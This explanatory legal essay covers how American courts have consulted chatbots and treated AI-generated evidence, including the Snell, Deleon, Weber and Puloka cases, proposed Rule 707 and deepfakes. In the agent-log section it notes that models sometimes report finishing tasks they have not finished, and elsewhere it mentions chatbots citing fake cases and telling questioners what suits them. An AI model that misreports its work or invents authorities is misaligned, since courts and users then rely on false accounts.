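The first was Kevin Newsom of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. He wrote about ChatGPT in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). Snell, a landscaper, had sunk a family's trampoline into the ground by digging a pit, building retaining walls and fitting a wooden cap on top of them. A girl later fell and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued. Snell's insurance covered injuries arising from "landscaping", a word the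 policy did not define, and the insurer refused to defend him.

All three judges ruled for the insurer without deciding what the word means. Snell had ticked "No" when his application asked whether he built or installed recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. Newsom joined the court's opinion and added a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result) about the word's meaning, which he had been stuck on before the court found another way to decide the case.

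American judges generally give the words of a contract or statute their ordinary meaning unless something points to a technical one. Newsom looked up "landscaping" in several dictionaries but could not find a single test for it. Requiring the improvement to be natural would exclude walkways, and requiring an aesthetic purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which he had once done and thought of as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's pit didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why. He then told a clerk, on what he calls a lark, that he wondered what ChatGPT thought.

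They asked ChatGPT two questions: what the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" is, and whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. Its definition included paths, fences and water features as well as plants, and practical purposes as well as aesthetic ones, which matched Newsom's own sense of the word. It answered yes to the second question. Google's Bard gave a similar definition, but its answer about the trampoline was that it depended on how broadly one defines the word and that there was "no right or wrong answer". Newsom took the two chatbots' answers to indicate that the work "just might be landscaping". That is a fair summary, but Bard's answer, like the dictionaries, left the trampoline question unsettled.

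Newsom's main argument for consulting chatbots is based on their training data. Ordinary meaning depends on how people talk, and developers train the models on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. A model should therefore be able to predict how people normally use a word. Newsom described the model as a statistical map of which words tend to appear near which others, a far better description than the "super search engine" of the lawyer in *Mata*.

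He also argued that the models can tell from context whether a "bat" is an animal or a piece of sporting equipment, that they are cheap, and that a judge can print the questions and answers in full, whereas judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. He thought the rival empirical methods were worse. Polling the public is impractical in an ordinary lawsuit, and critics of corpus linguistics, which counts how often words occur together in large collections of text, say the compilers have too much control over what goes in.

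Newsom proposed only that judges consider chatbots as one aid alongside dictionaries. He came to think his second question had probably been a mistake, because judges should use a chatbot, like a dictionary, to help with what a word means, and then apply the word to the facts themselves. LawProse, a legal-writing company, predicted that people would remember the concurrence as the first important judicial use of AI, but noted that nearly all of it is dictum. Its founder, Bryan Garner, co-wrote the book from which Newsom took the ordinary-meaning rule.

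### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

Newsom returned to the subject just over three months later in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a case before the same court. Joseph Deleon had paid for cigarettes in a convenience store, pointed a gun at the cashier when the register opened, and left with the money about a minute later. The record contains no evidence that he touched the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines add two levels to a robbery if the robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court's precedents applied this to any robber who left the victim no choice but to comply. The three judges upheld the increase because those precedents bound them, but all three wrote or joined concurrences arguing that the precedents were wrong.

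Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase. He asked ChatGPT for its ordinary meaning, then asked Claude, and then, for no reason he could recall, asked Claude again. Claude's second answer differed slightly from its first. This, he writes, "rocked me back on my heels a little bit", since a printed dictionary doesn't change between two readings.

So he ran a "mini-experiment" on August 9, 2024, asking free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time. The answers varied in length and number of examples but shared what he called a common core. ChatGPT and Claude referred to physical force, physical means or physical barriers in every answer, and Gemini's examples all involved a human touch or a solid object. One of his clerks also put the question to a paid service with the "temperature",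 which controls how randomly each next word is chosen, set to zero. That answer distinguished physical measures from "verbal commands or psychological tactics", which supports Deleon's argument.

Newsom read technical papers to find the cause of the variation and learned that some randomness is built into the chat products. He then decided that the variation counted in their favour. He reasoned that if someone could ask every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, the answers would differ in wording but agree in substance, and that shared substance would be the ordinary meaning.

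### What the answers are a sample of

The comparison with a street survey is weaker than it looks, because asking Claude to define a phrase ten times is closer to asking one very well-read person ten times than to asking ten people. Survey answers differ because the respondents differ, whereas Claude's definitions differ because each is a random draw from the same set of probabilities. Those probabilities partly reflect the variety of the training text, but repeating the question mainly measures how consistent the model's output is.

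Newsom's account also leaves out the further training that shapes a model's answers. The definitions in his appendix are tidy and full of examples, and several end by offering to elaborate, unlike ordinary speech. They show what a product generates when asked for a definition, which is only indirect evidence of how people use the phrase.

The training text also represents speakers unequally. A person who posts all day contributes more of it than one who never writes online, and a company with ten thousand product pages contributes more than either. Newsom acknowledged part of this problem, that people with poor internet access may be missing, and replied that dictionary editors rely on written sources too. That is true, but it only shows that chatbots share a weakness with dictionaries. He also found an example of the problem. In parts of the South and Midlands of the United States, a "toboggan"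 is a woolly hat, but ChatGPT's answer mentioned only the sled. He could spot the omission because Merriam-Webster lists both senses.

Linguists and lawyers have developed these objections at length, including Waldon, Schneider and colleagues in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It*. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, summarises several of them, including doubts about whether the models give legitimate evidence of ordinary usage, demonstrations that their answers to legal questions are unstable, and the risk that litigants will plant text for models to learn from. Newsom had anticipated this last risk, but thought that nobody could add enough text to shift a model trained on 400 billion words and that a judge could guard against tampering by asking several models.

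Nielsen and colleagues also criticize the chat window, which shows one answer from one model, hides the other answers that model could have given, and makes it tedious to repeat a question or keep records. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court issued *Snell*. Newsom mentioned this but did not say whether he had tried Gemini. When Nielsen and colleagues repeated his questions about a year later, the answers from Google's models had changed in direction as well as wording. They recommend software such as ChainForge, a free research tool that sends a question to several models many times and saves every result.

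Newsom had already said that he used the ordinary products in *Deleon* because judges, lawyers and citizens will use them. His best defence is that he printed his questions and answers, which let others rerun the questions and find the weakness. Better software would solve the problem of repetition but not of sampling. A judge who ran a thousand queries would know precisely what a model generates, but would still have to show that it matches what people mean.

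Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to chatbots in hard cases, where they are least sure of themselves and an answer is most likely to sway them. Newsom did so in *Snell*, after spending hours on the word. The definitions are also least useful in those cases. All thirty answers in *Deleon* may share a core meaning, but the dispute was about a borderline case. The first of Claude's ten answers listed blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint. Another federal appeals court had upheld the same sentence increase for robbers who pointed guns at their victims, told them not to move, and blocked one victim's path. Neither that answer nor the shared meaning settles whether pointing a gun across a counter counts as physical restraint.

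### A dog in a hot car

Judges may research legal questions, such as the meaning of a word in a statute, for themselves. Facts are supposed to come from the evidence, though judges and juries may use common sense to interpret it. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a trial judge had convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for an hour and twenty minutes, with the windows down a few inches, on a day that reached 98 degrees Fahrenheit. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed by two votes to one because the prosecution had not proved how hot the car was or that Cinnamon had shown any distress, and common knowledge could not replace that proof.

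Judge Deahl, dissenting, thought the dog was obviously in danger and checked this with ChatGPT. Deahl asked whether leaving a dog in those conditions is harmful, and ChatGPT answered that it is "very harmful". Deahl then asked about the facts of a 1970 case, in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at about 25 degrees. This time the answer amounted to "it depends". Deahl thought the contrast matched the difference between proof beyond a reasonable doubt and something less.

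In a footnote to his dissent, Deahl concedes that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, because it can also name the forty-first element of the periodic table (niobium). He claims only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. But that argument uses ChatGPT as a reference book, and any veterinary guide would have done as well. The majority consulted two such sources, the Department of Energy on how much shade cools the air and the American Kennel Club on dogs' coats, but expressly declined to rely on them because a trial might have shown them to be wrong.

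The majority responded to Deahl by asking ChatGPT about a car from an earlier case, in which the court had held that prosecutors failed to prove a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated that such a car would have been worth between $3,000 and $5,000, so its confidence evidently did not match the court's standard of proof. Deahl then asked whether it would say "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the car was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT answered that the car likely was, but that certainty depended on mileage and condition. When he used the same wording about the dog, it answered "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt". Newsom had worried about people deliberately shopping for answers, but this exchange shows that people can also get answers that suit them just by asking reasonable questions.

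Judge Howard, who voted with the majority, wrote separately about the chatbot and approved of what both colleagues had done, since neither had delegated the decision to it. He was concerned about confidentiality. A judge who uploads briefs for a summary before the court announces who will hear the case may reveal that he is on the panel, and a judge who drafts a ruling with a chatbot may leak it. These warnings are sensible, but they rest on a partly mistaken picture of who could see the data. Howard wrote that if someone loaded unredacted records into a tool that trains on its users' data, ChatGPT's estimated 300 million users would potentially have access to them. The provider would have access, but other users would see something only if the company trained a model on the records and the model happened to reproduce them. Howard allows elsewhere in the opinion that the odds of this may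 be tiny.

None of this affected Ross's acquittal. Deahl called the ChatGPT passage "color commentary", and the majority's reasons stand without the Dodge.

### Copilot and the trustee

The Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, which handles wills and trusts, decided *In re Weber* in 2024. The beneficiary of a family trust complained that the trustee had kept a holiday property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the money. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming that the trust had sold the property for $250,000 in 2004 and put the money into a Vanguard index fund. Ranson had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, but he could not remember what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had used, or explain how it worked.

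The judge asked Copilot to do the calculation on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The spread is only about 0.3 percent, but the judge thought any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. A month earlier Newsom had welcomed the same kind of variation. Their conclusions are compatible, because two differently worded definitions can both be right, but an investment with fixed dates has only one value, so at least two of the three figures must have been wrong. The test measured consistency rather than accuracy, since three identical answers could all have been wrong. The judge did not work out the correct figure from the fund's published returns, so the size of Copilot's error is unknown.

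The judge then asked Copilot if it was accurate, if it was reliable, and if its calculations were "reliable enough for use in court". Copilot replied that it aimed to be accurate, that it did its best to be reliable, and that experts should always verify its figures before anyone used them in court. The judge concluded from these replies that "even Copilot itself self-checks and relies on human oversight", and that its developers clearly recognise the need for a trained person to supervise it.

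Under the ruling, a lawyer who wants to introduce AI-generated evidence must first disclose that AI was used, and the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing, at which a New York court decides whether experts in the relevant field generally accept a method. The judge had a good reason for this that did not depend on Copilot's replies. In an earlier case, New York's highest court had accepted DNA-analysis software only after experts explained its mathematics and pointed to peer-reviewed studies, whereas Ranson could not name any publication supporting his use of Copilot.

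The judge wrote "holds" but did not need the rule to decide the case. The trustee had done nothing wrong, so there was no loss to calculate, and the judge had already rejected Ranson's figures because Ranson used the wrong dates, left out taxes and ignored the property's actual sale for $485,000. The ruling also defines AI very broadly, to include any "computational mechanism to simulate human intelligence", which might cover much ordinary accounting software.

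### Asking a chatbot about itself

The *Weber* judge treated the chatbot as a witness to its own reliability or role. So did the lawyer in *Mata* when he asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, and prosecutors in 2026 when they asked Claude whether it gives legal advice. Deahl came close to doing the same by asking ChatGPT what it could say beyond a reasonable doubt.

Some readers of *Weber* accepted this without comment. Hodgson Russ' *Baby Did a Bad Bad Thing, So She Can't Be Executor*, a law firm's review of recent cases, includes the heading "Microsoft Copilot Crumbles Under Cross-Examination". A comment signed Ralph Artigliere, on eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert's Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024), calls Copilot's advice about verifying its figures the best lesson of the opinion. The advice is good, but Copilot is a poor authority for it, because if its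 statements about investments need independent checking, its statements about itself do too.

A chatbot generates statements about its own accuracy the same way it generates any other text. They are shaped by what the training text said about AI systems, by further training in which the company may have taught the model to add warnings, and by any instructions the company places ahead of the conversation. None of these normally includes a record of how often the model gets compound returns wrong. The model also has no access to its conversations with other people, and its explanation of an earlier answer may be wrong. The wording of the question matters too. The same software gave a cheerful "You bet" when asked "Are you reliable" but answered cautiously when the words "in court" were added.

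Courts have reasons for listening to human witnesses that don't apply to Copilot. A witness swears an oath, risks prosecution for lying, and can remember what happened. People also tend to believe someone who admits a weakness, because the admission can hurt the person making it. Copilot had nothing to lose by recommending a second opinion, and it would probably have recommended one whether its calculations were excellent or terrible.

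The judge's inference about the developers is more reasonable, because a company that trains its product to give warnings presumably wants users to see them. But Microsoft's terms and technical documents would be better evidence of what Microsoft believes, and a Microsoft engineer could answer questions about them under oath.

The better way to learn about a chatbot is to watch what it does. Repeating the calculation on three computers did this on a small scale, but a proper test would have compared repeated calculations with known answers. In *Snell*, Newsom mentioned two ways to gauge how firm an answer is: asking the model how confident it is, and asking the original question many times and counting how often the answer is the same. The count measures the model's behaviour, but a statement of confidence is just more generated text until somebody checks whether the answers a model calls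 certain are right more often.

### How many judges use AI

Colorado Lawyer (2026), a bar journal, retold both of Newsom's concurrences in its August issue. Judges who publish their chatbot queries may be unusual. The best evidence of what other judges do is a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. One co-author, Xavier Rodriguez, is a federal trial judge. According to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), the researchers believe it is the first such study based on a random sample of federal judges.

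The researchers drew 502 names from a list of 1,738 active federal judges, leaving out the Supreme Court and some specialised courts, and emailed them a short questionnaire in December 2025. They received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3 percent. The questionnaire listed twelve AI products, and 61.6 percent of respondents had used at least one in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. The most used was Westlaw's AI research feature, at 38.4 percent, followed by ChatGPT, at 28.6 percent.

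Legal research was by far the most common use, at 30 percent, followed by document review at 15.5 percent. Two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions. Another five used it to "inform" decisions, which is presumably the closest category to what Newsom and Deahl did. In the written replies, one judge described using AI "as a tool, like a treatise" before starting research, and another used it to find authoritative sources without relying on its answers. A third reported that a law clerk, out of curiosity, had asked an AI program for a memo on a question she had already researched, and that ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

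The 60 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how many federal judges use AI. It represents 69 people, and chance alone could put it off by about nine points either way. A bigger problem is that judges interested in AI may have been more willing to reply, or judges who use it may have been reluctant to admit it. The replies are also inconsistent. Asked later what they used AI for, 51 percent chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed products, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges overlooked their occasional use or didn't think it worth mentioning. Some may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey gives almost no indication of how many of Newsom's colleagues consult a chatbot without writing about it.

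## From 2024: AI output offered as evidence

Newsom and Deahl could consult ChatGPT without deciding what kind of evidence its answers were, because no party had offered them as evidence. But when one side wants to put a machine's output before a jury and the other side objects, the judge has to use an existing category of evidence, because American law has no separate one for AI. The choice of category determines what the side offering the output must prove.

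### Instrument, expert, speaker or forgery

Suppose a prosecutor offers a program's finding that a face in a security video is the defendant's. If the judge treats the program as an instrument, like a radar gun, the prosecutor mainly has to authenticate the finding, which means showing that it is what the prosecutor says it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough proof for a reasonable jury to accept this. Rule 901(b)(9) lets the prosecutor provide that proof by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. For many electronic records, a written certificate can replace the witness. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses the criticism that this provision confuses authentication with reliability. A certificate can establish that a printout came from the program, but not that the program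 matched the right face.

If the judge treats the finding as an expert's opinion, the prosecutor has to show that the method is sound before the jury hears the result. The *Weber* judge wanted to apply the *Frye* test of general acceptance to AI-generated evidence. That test comes from a 1923 decision that excluded an early lie detector, and Washington State uses it too. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), under which the judge also considers whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, and whether other scientists have reviewed it. Federal Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The expert normally testifies in person, so the defence can cross-examine them.

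A judge could also think of the program as a speaker. That raises the hearsay rule, which generally bars a witness from repeating what someone said outside court to prove that it is true, because the other side can't question the person who said it. If the defendant claims that somebody used AI to fabricate the security video itself, the dispute is about forgery, which is again a question of authentication, with the same low standard of proof.

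### Why hearsay rules fit badly

The federal rules define hearsay in terms of a "declarant", the person who made the statement, so courts have mostly held that a machine's output cannot be hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man arrested near the Mexican border said he had been on the Mexican side. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a digital tack marking the place of arrest and its coordinates. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the tack was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically from coordinates, so no person had asserted anything. If someone had placed and labelled the tack by hand, the court said, the label would be hearsay.

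That reasoning works better for a tack, which the program puts in the same place every time, than for a paragraph accusing someone of a crime. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reprints the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. If a colleague had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a court would exclude them unless an exception applied.

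The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts amendments for the federal courts, took a different view. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, its chair Jesse Furman (2026), the judge who declined to sanction Michael Cohen, wrote that the hearsay rule probably does not apply because the rule's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This does not fully answer Bellin, since nobody can cross-examine a dead person either, and the rule excludes what that person said unless there is a reason to trust it.

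The exceptions are a bigger difficulty because many of them depend on beliefs about human psychology. A court may admit what someone blurted out just after an accident, because shock is thought to leave no time to invent a story. It may also admit a statement that harmed the speaker's own interests, because people rarely make such statements unless they are true. Neither reason applies to a language model, which can generate an admission of its own unreliability without any consequence to itself, as Copilot did in *Weber*. A residual exception covers statements with enough guarantees of trustworthiness, but a judge applying it to a chatbot would have to decide whether the output is reliable, much as under the expert rules. In practice, Bellin's proposal would therefore mainly change the default, so that a witness could no longer repeat an AI's conclusion with nothing to support it. A user's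 own messages to a chatbot are simpler to deal with because a person wrote them.

### State v. Puloka

The best-known American ruling on AI-enhanced evidence came from a murder case in Washington State. Joshua Puloka killed three people in a shooting at a bar in 2021, two of them bystanders. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he argued that he had tried to calm the situation and then fired in self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The original video was already in evidence, but it was blurry and low-resolution, so the defence had an expert sharpen it with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, and asked to show the jury the enhanced version as well.

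The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the enhanced frames had about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, typically by averaging nearby ones, so extra pixels alone are not suspicious. An AI tool instead adds detail based on patterns in the footage its developers trained it on. The result may show a crisp edge where the camera recorded a smear, and the edge may be in the wrong place. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* reports that the court accepted testimony that the process had removed information, added information not in the originals, and changed shapes. The defence expert did not know what footage the developers had used for training.

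On March 29, 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. It failed the *Frye* test because the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts generally accept the technique. He also excluded it under the state's rule on expert testimony and, separately, under the rule that lets a judge exclude evidence when the risk of confusion substantially outweighs its value. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes his concern about a "time-consuming trial within a trial" over a process that other experts could not review. In the same month, Topaz Labs wrote on its forum that it did not recommend the product for forensic or legal use.

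McCullough wrote that the software shows what the model "thinks" should be there. That fairly summarizes the technical objection, and he put the word in quotation marks, though it sounds like a folk model. How he classified the software mattered more than that word. Had he treated it as a magnifying glass, there would have been no novel technique to test under *Frye*. He had good reason not to, because the software, unlike a magnifying glass, adds material derived from other people's videos. His ruling leaves room for a tool that researchers have tested on blurred footage whose true content they know.

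### Proposed Rule 707

Puloka's lawyers had called an expert, so McCullough could apply the usual test for experts. The federal committee was more concerned about a party who calls no expert and offers the output directly, or through a technician who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button". Rule 702 does not clearly apply to the technician, who gives no opinion. A party could then get a machine's conclusion to the jury with less scrutiny than a human expert's identical conclusion would receive.

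The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", and its note gave a mercury thermometer and an electronic scale as examples.

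Under the rule, courts consider what would happen if a human gave the same conclusion, without calling the machine an expert. This is a more careful use of the comparison than most judges have made. The committee was concerned that the jury would use AI output as it uses an expert's opinion. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by Becker, a Florida business lawyer, objected that AI output is not testimony and expresses no human opinion, which is true but does not address that concern.

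The comparison is weaker when it comes to proving reliability. It suits a program with one fixed task, such as comparing DNA samples, because researchers can run the program on samples with known answers and count the errors. A general chatbot has no fixed task, so a low error rate on contract questions is little evidence that it can estimate a car's speed accurately. The provider may also have replaced the model by the time anyone tests it.

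By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The most common complaint was about the words "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that, taken literally, they cover a computer printout. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, also found the rule too broad. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant. Others feared that the rule would let parties present AI conclusions without an expert, the opposite of what the committee intended.

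People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. A witness in US Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched the case law in January and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The Justice Department called the problem anticipatory and said it preferred no rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases, and Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were seeing such evidence. These accounts are compatible, because "AI" includes face recognition and other software that is not generative, and many disputes over evidence never produce a published opinion.

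At its meeting in May 2026, the committee preferred a redraft that made four main changes:

- It replaced "machine-generated evidence" with evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence".
- It ordinarily required an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the output, but allowed other proof, such as convincing validation studies, in exceptional circumstances.
- It required reasonable notice to the other side.
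- It dropped the exemption for simple instruments and instead exempted facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

The redraft also borrowed a 2020 statute's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The committee had changed the wording largely to avoid covering ordinary machines, but read literally, this definition includes a thermostat, which decides when to run the furnace. That might not matter often, since the rule still applies only where a human witness would need to be an expert.

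The note to the redraft contains its own folk model. It says nobody can explain how some systems reach a result "because the machine has developed the ability to program itself". The developers' training procedure actually sets the numbers inside the model, which are hard to interpret because no person chose them one by one. The mistake does little harm here, because the note lets a party overcome the difficulty by showing how the developers trained the system and proving a low error rate. It would do more harm if a court later quoted the sentence to argue that nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

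The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment and to hear from technologists and litigators first. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June, the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committees, took no action on the rule. The evidence proposals published that August concerned only Rules 104 and 902, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether Rule 707 and a separate rule on deepfakes were necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward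 mothballing" the project.

### Fabricated recordings

Rule 707 deals with output that everyone agrees came from AI. In other cases, the parties dispute whether an image or recording is a deepfake, a realistic fabrication made with AI. The committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for these disputes but is holding it in reserve. A party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Under the present rule, a video can usually be shown to the jury if a witness recognises the people in it, even though a good fake would fool the witness too.

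Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Justice Department, asked how anyone could make the initial showing if the fakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, answered that there may be other signs, such as which device a file came from. Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant might meet the requirement simply by swearing he was not the person in the video. Other members thought the existing rules were adequate because courts have always dealt with forgeries and presenting one is a crime.

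The committee has little evidence of how common the problem is. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges, and only 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge. That low number is a reason not to hurry, but the survey counted challenges judges had encountered, so a fake that nobody suspected would not appear in it.

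In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the judge detected a poor fake. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial and submitted videos in support, including one that appeared to show a witness describing events. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was flat, the mouth did not match the words, and the expressions repeated. She concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes, and in September 2025 she dismissed the whole case. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected but not proved that the videos were AI-generated. She refused in November.

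Kolakowski did not need a new rule or a theory of AI. She treated the video as a forged document and dismissed the case, a penalty courts already had for serious dishonesty. The case therefore supports the committee members who trust existing law, but only for fakes that a judge can spot by watching. The draft rule would matter most for less obvious fakes.

People may also dismiss real recordings as fake, a problem lawyers call the "liar's dividend". *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that Canadian judges should neither accept such a claim just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Ontario is going further than the American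 committee. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that its Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

### The likeness of Christopher Pelkey

An Arizona family used similar technology openly. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. At Horcasitas's sentencing for manslaughter in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, presented a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother addressed the court in words she had written. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation, told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and spoke of forgiveness.

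The usual objections did not arise in the same way at sentencing, where evidence rules apply loosely or not at all. Arizona also gives the families of homicide victims wide freedom in how they address the judge. Nobody offered the video to prove what had happened, and the family disclosed how they had made it. In substance, the video was Wales's opinion of what her brother would have said, which she could have read aloud.

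Judge Todd Lang told the family "I love that AI" and said he had heard the forgiveness and felt it was genuine. He knew the account was theirs, because he also told them that they had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it", though his first remarks alone could suggest that he had mistaken the likeness for the dead man. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecutors had requested. Wales had asked for the maximum, and Lang remarked that he had not heard her brother ask for it.

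The likeness probably did not lengthen the sentence, since its message was forgiveness. It could still have affected Lang in ways a letter would not, because a familiar face and voice can make a guess about someone's views feel like testimony from that person. Horcasitas's lawyer filed a notice of appeal within hours and said an appeals court would probably consider whether Lang had relied improperly on the video.

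### An AI agent's log

None of these cases involved an AI agent's record of its own work, but such records will become common as businesses use agents for routine tasks. Suppose a café chain has an agent that orders its supplies. A supplier sues for the price of twelve coffee machines, and the chain replies that its agent cancelled the order in time. To prove this, the chain offers the agent's log. It contains an automatic record of the software sending a cancellation email at 10:42, the text of the supplier's reply, and the model's summary, "I cancelled the order and the supplier agreed."

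The chain would first have to authenticate the log. An engineer could do this by explaining how the software records events or by signing a certificate. This is usually easy, but it gets harder if the agent had permission to edit the file, because the supplier could then argue that the agent wrote part of it.

Under the reasoning of *Lizarraga-Tirado*, the automatic entry is not hearsay, because no person made it. The supplier's reply is a person's statement, but the rules allow a party to use its opponent's own statements against it. If a delivery company had written the reply, the chain would need a hearsay exception to prove that the reply was true. The summary is the part most likely to be wrong, since models sometimes report finishing tasks they have not finished. But no person made it, so the hearsay rule doesn't exclude it under the present definition of hearsay.

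Rule 707 would probably not exclude it either. Owens and Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, a tool that police use on phones. Copying a phone's contents may need no expert, but using software to infer the owner's key contacts is analysis, which should face the reliability test. The automatic entry about the email is like a copy. The summary does more than copy, but an employee who testified "I cancelled the order" would be an ordinary witness describing their own act, not an expert. Rule 702 wouldn't apply to that testimony, so Rule 707, which depends on this comparison with a human witness, wouldn't apply to the summary.

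The employee, however, would testify under oath from personal knowledge, and the supplier's lawyer could cross-examine them, while the summary has none of those safeguards. Under Bellin's proposal, the chain would have to find a hearsay exception for the summary. The most likely exception is the one for regular business records, which still lets a judge exclude a record if the way it was made suggests that it is untrustworthy. Under current law, a judge could admit the automatic entry and the emails but exclude the summary as misleading.

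The parties could also look for evidence outside the log. If the cancellation email is in the supplier's inbox, nobody needs the model's description of it. If it isn't, the automatic entry may show only that the software issued a command to send an email, which may never have arrived.

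## From 2024: who answers for what a chatbot says

In a liability dispute, a chatbot's output has misled, defamed or hurt somebody, and the court has to decide who should pay. The candidates include the company that built the chatbot, the business that put it on a website, and the person who typed the question. In the United States, the first obstacle to a claim may be Section 230, which protects online services from liability for material their users supply, but not for material the services helped to create.

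### Host or author

In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a suit by the family of a student whom Islamic State gunmen had killed in Paris. The family argued that YouTube, which Google owns, had recommended the group's videos. The case did not involve AI-written text, but Justice Neil Gorsuch brought it up. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Gonzalez v Google Oral Argument*, he reads Section 230 as protecting services that pick, choose, analyse or digest content, which he understood to be what search engines typically do. He then said that AI "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", and that such content goes beyond those activities and is not protected. He offered this as a premise for a question about YouTube's recommendations, and his next words were "let's assume that's right". The Court disposed of the case that May without interpreting the statute, so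 the remark isn't even a dictum.

Suppose someone types a builder's name into a program and reads that he went to prison for fraud. If the program works as a search engine, it is showing a page that somebody else wrote, and the builder has to sue that person. If the program's maker counts as the author, there is no other "information content provider", so the maker has no immunity under Section 230. Chris Cox, who co-wrote that law as a congressman, takes the second view of chatbots, according to the magazine Reason.

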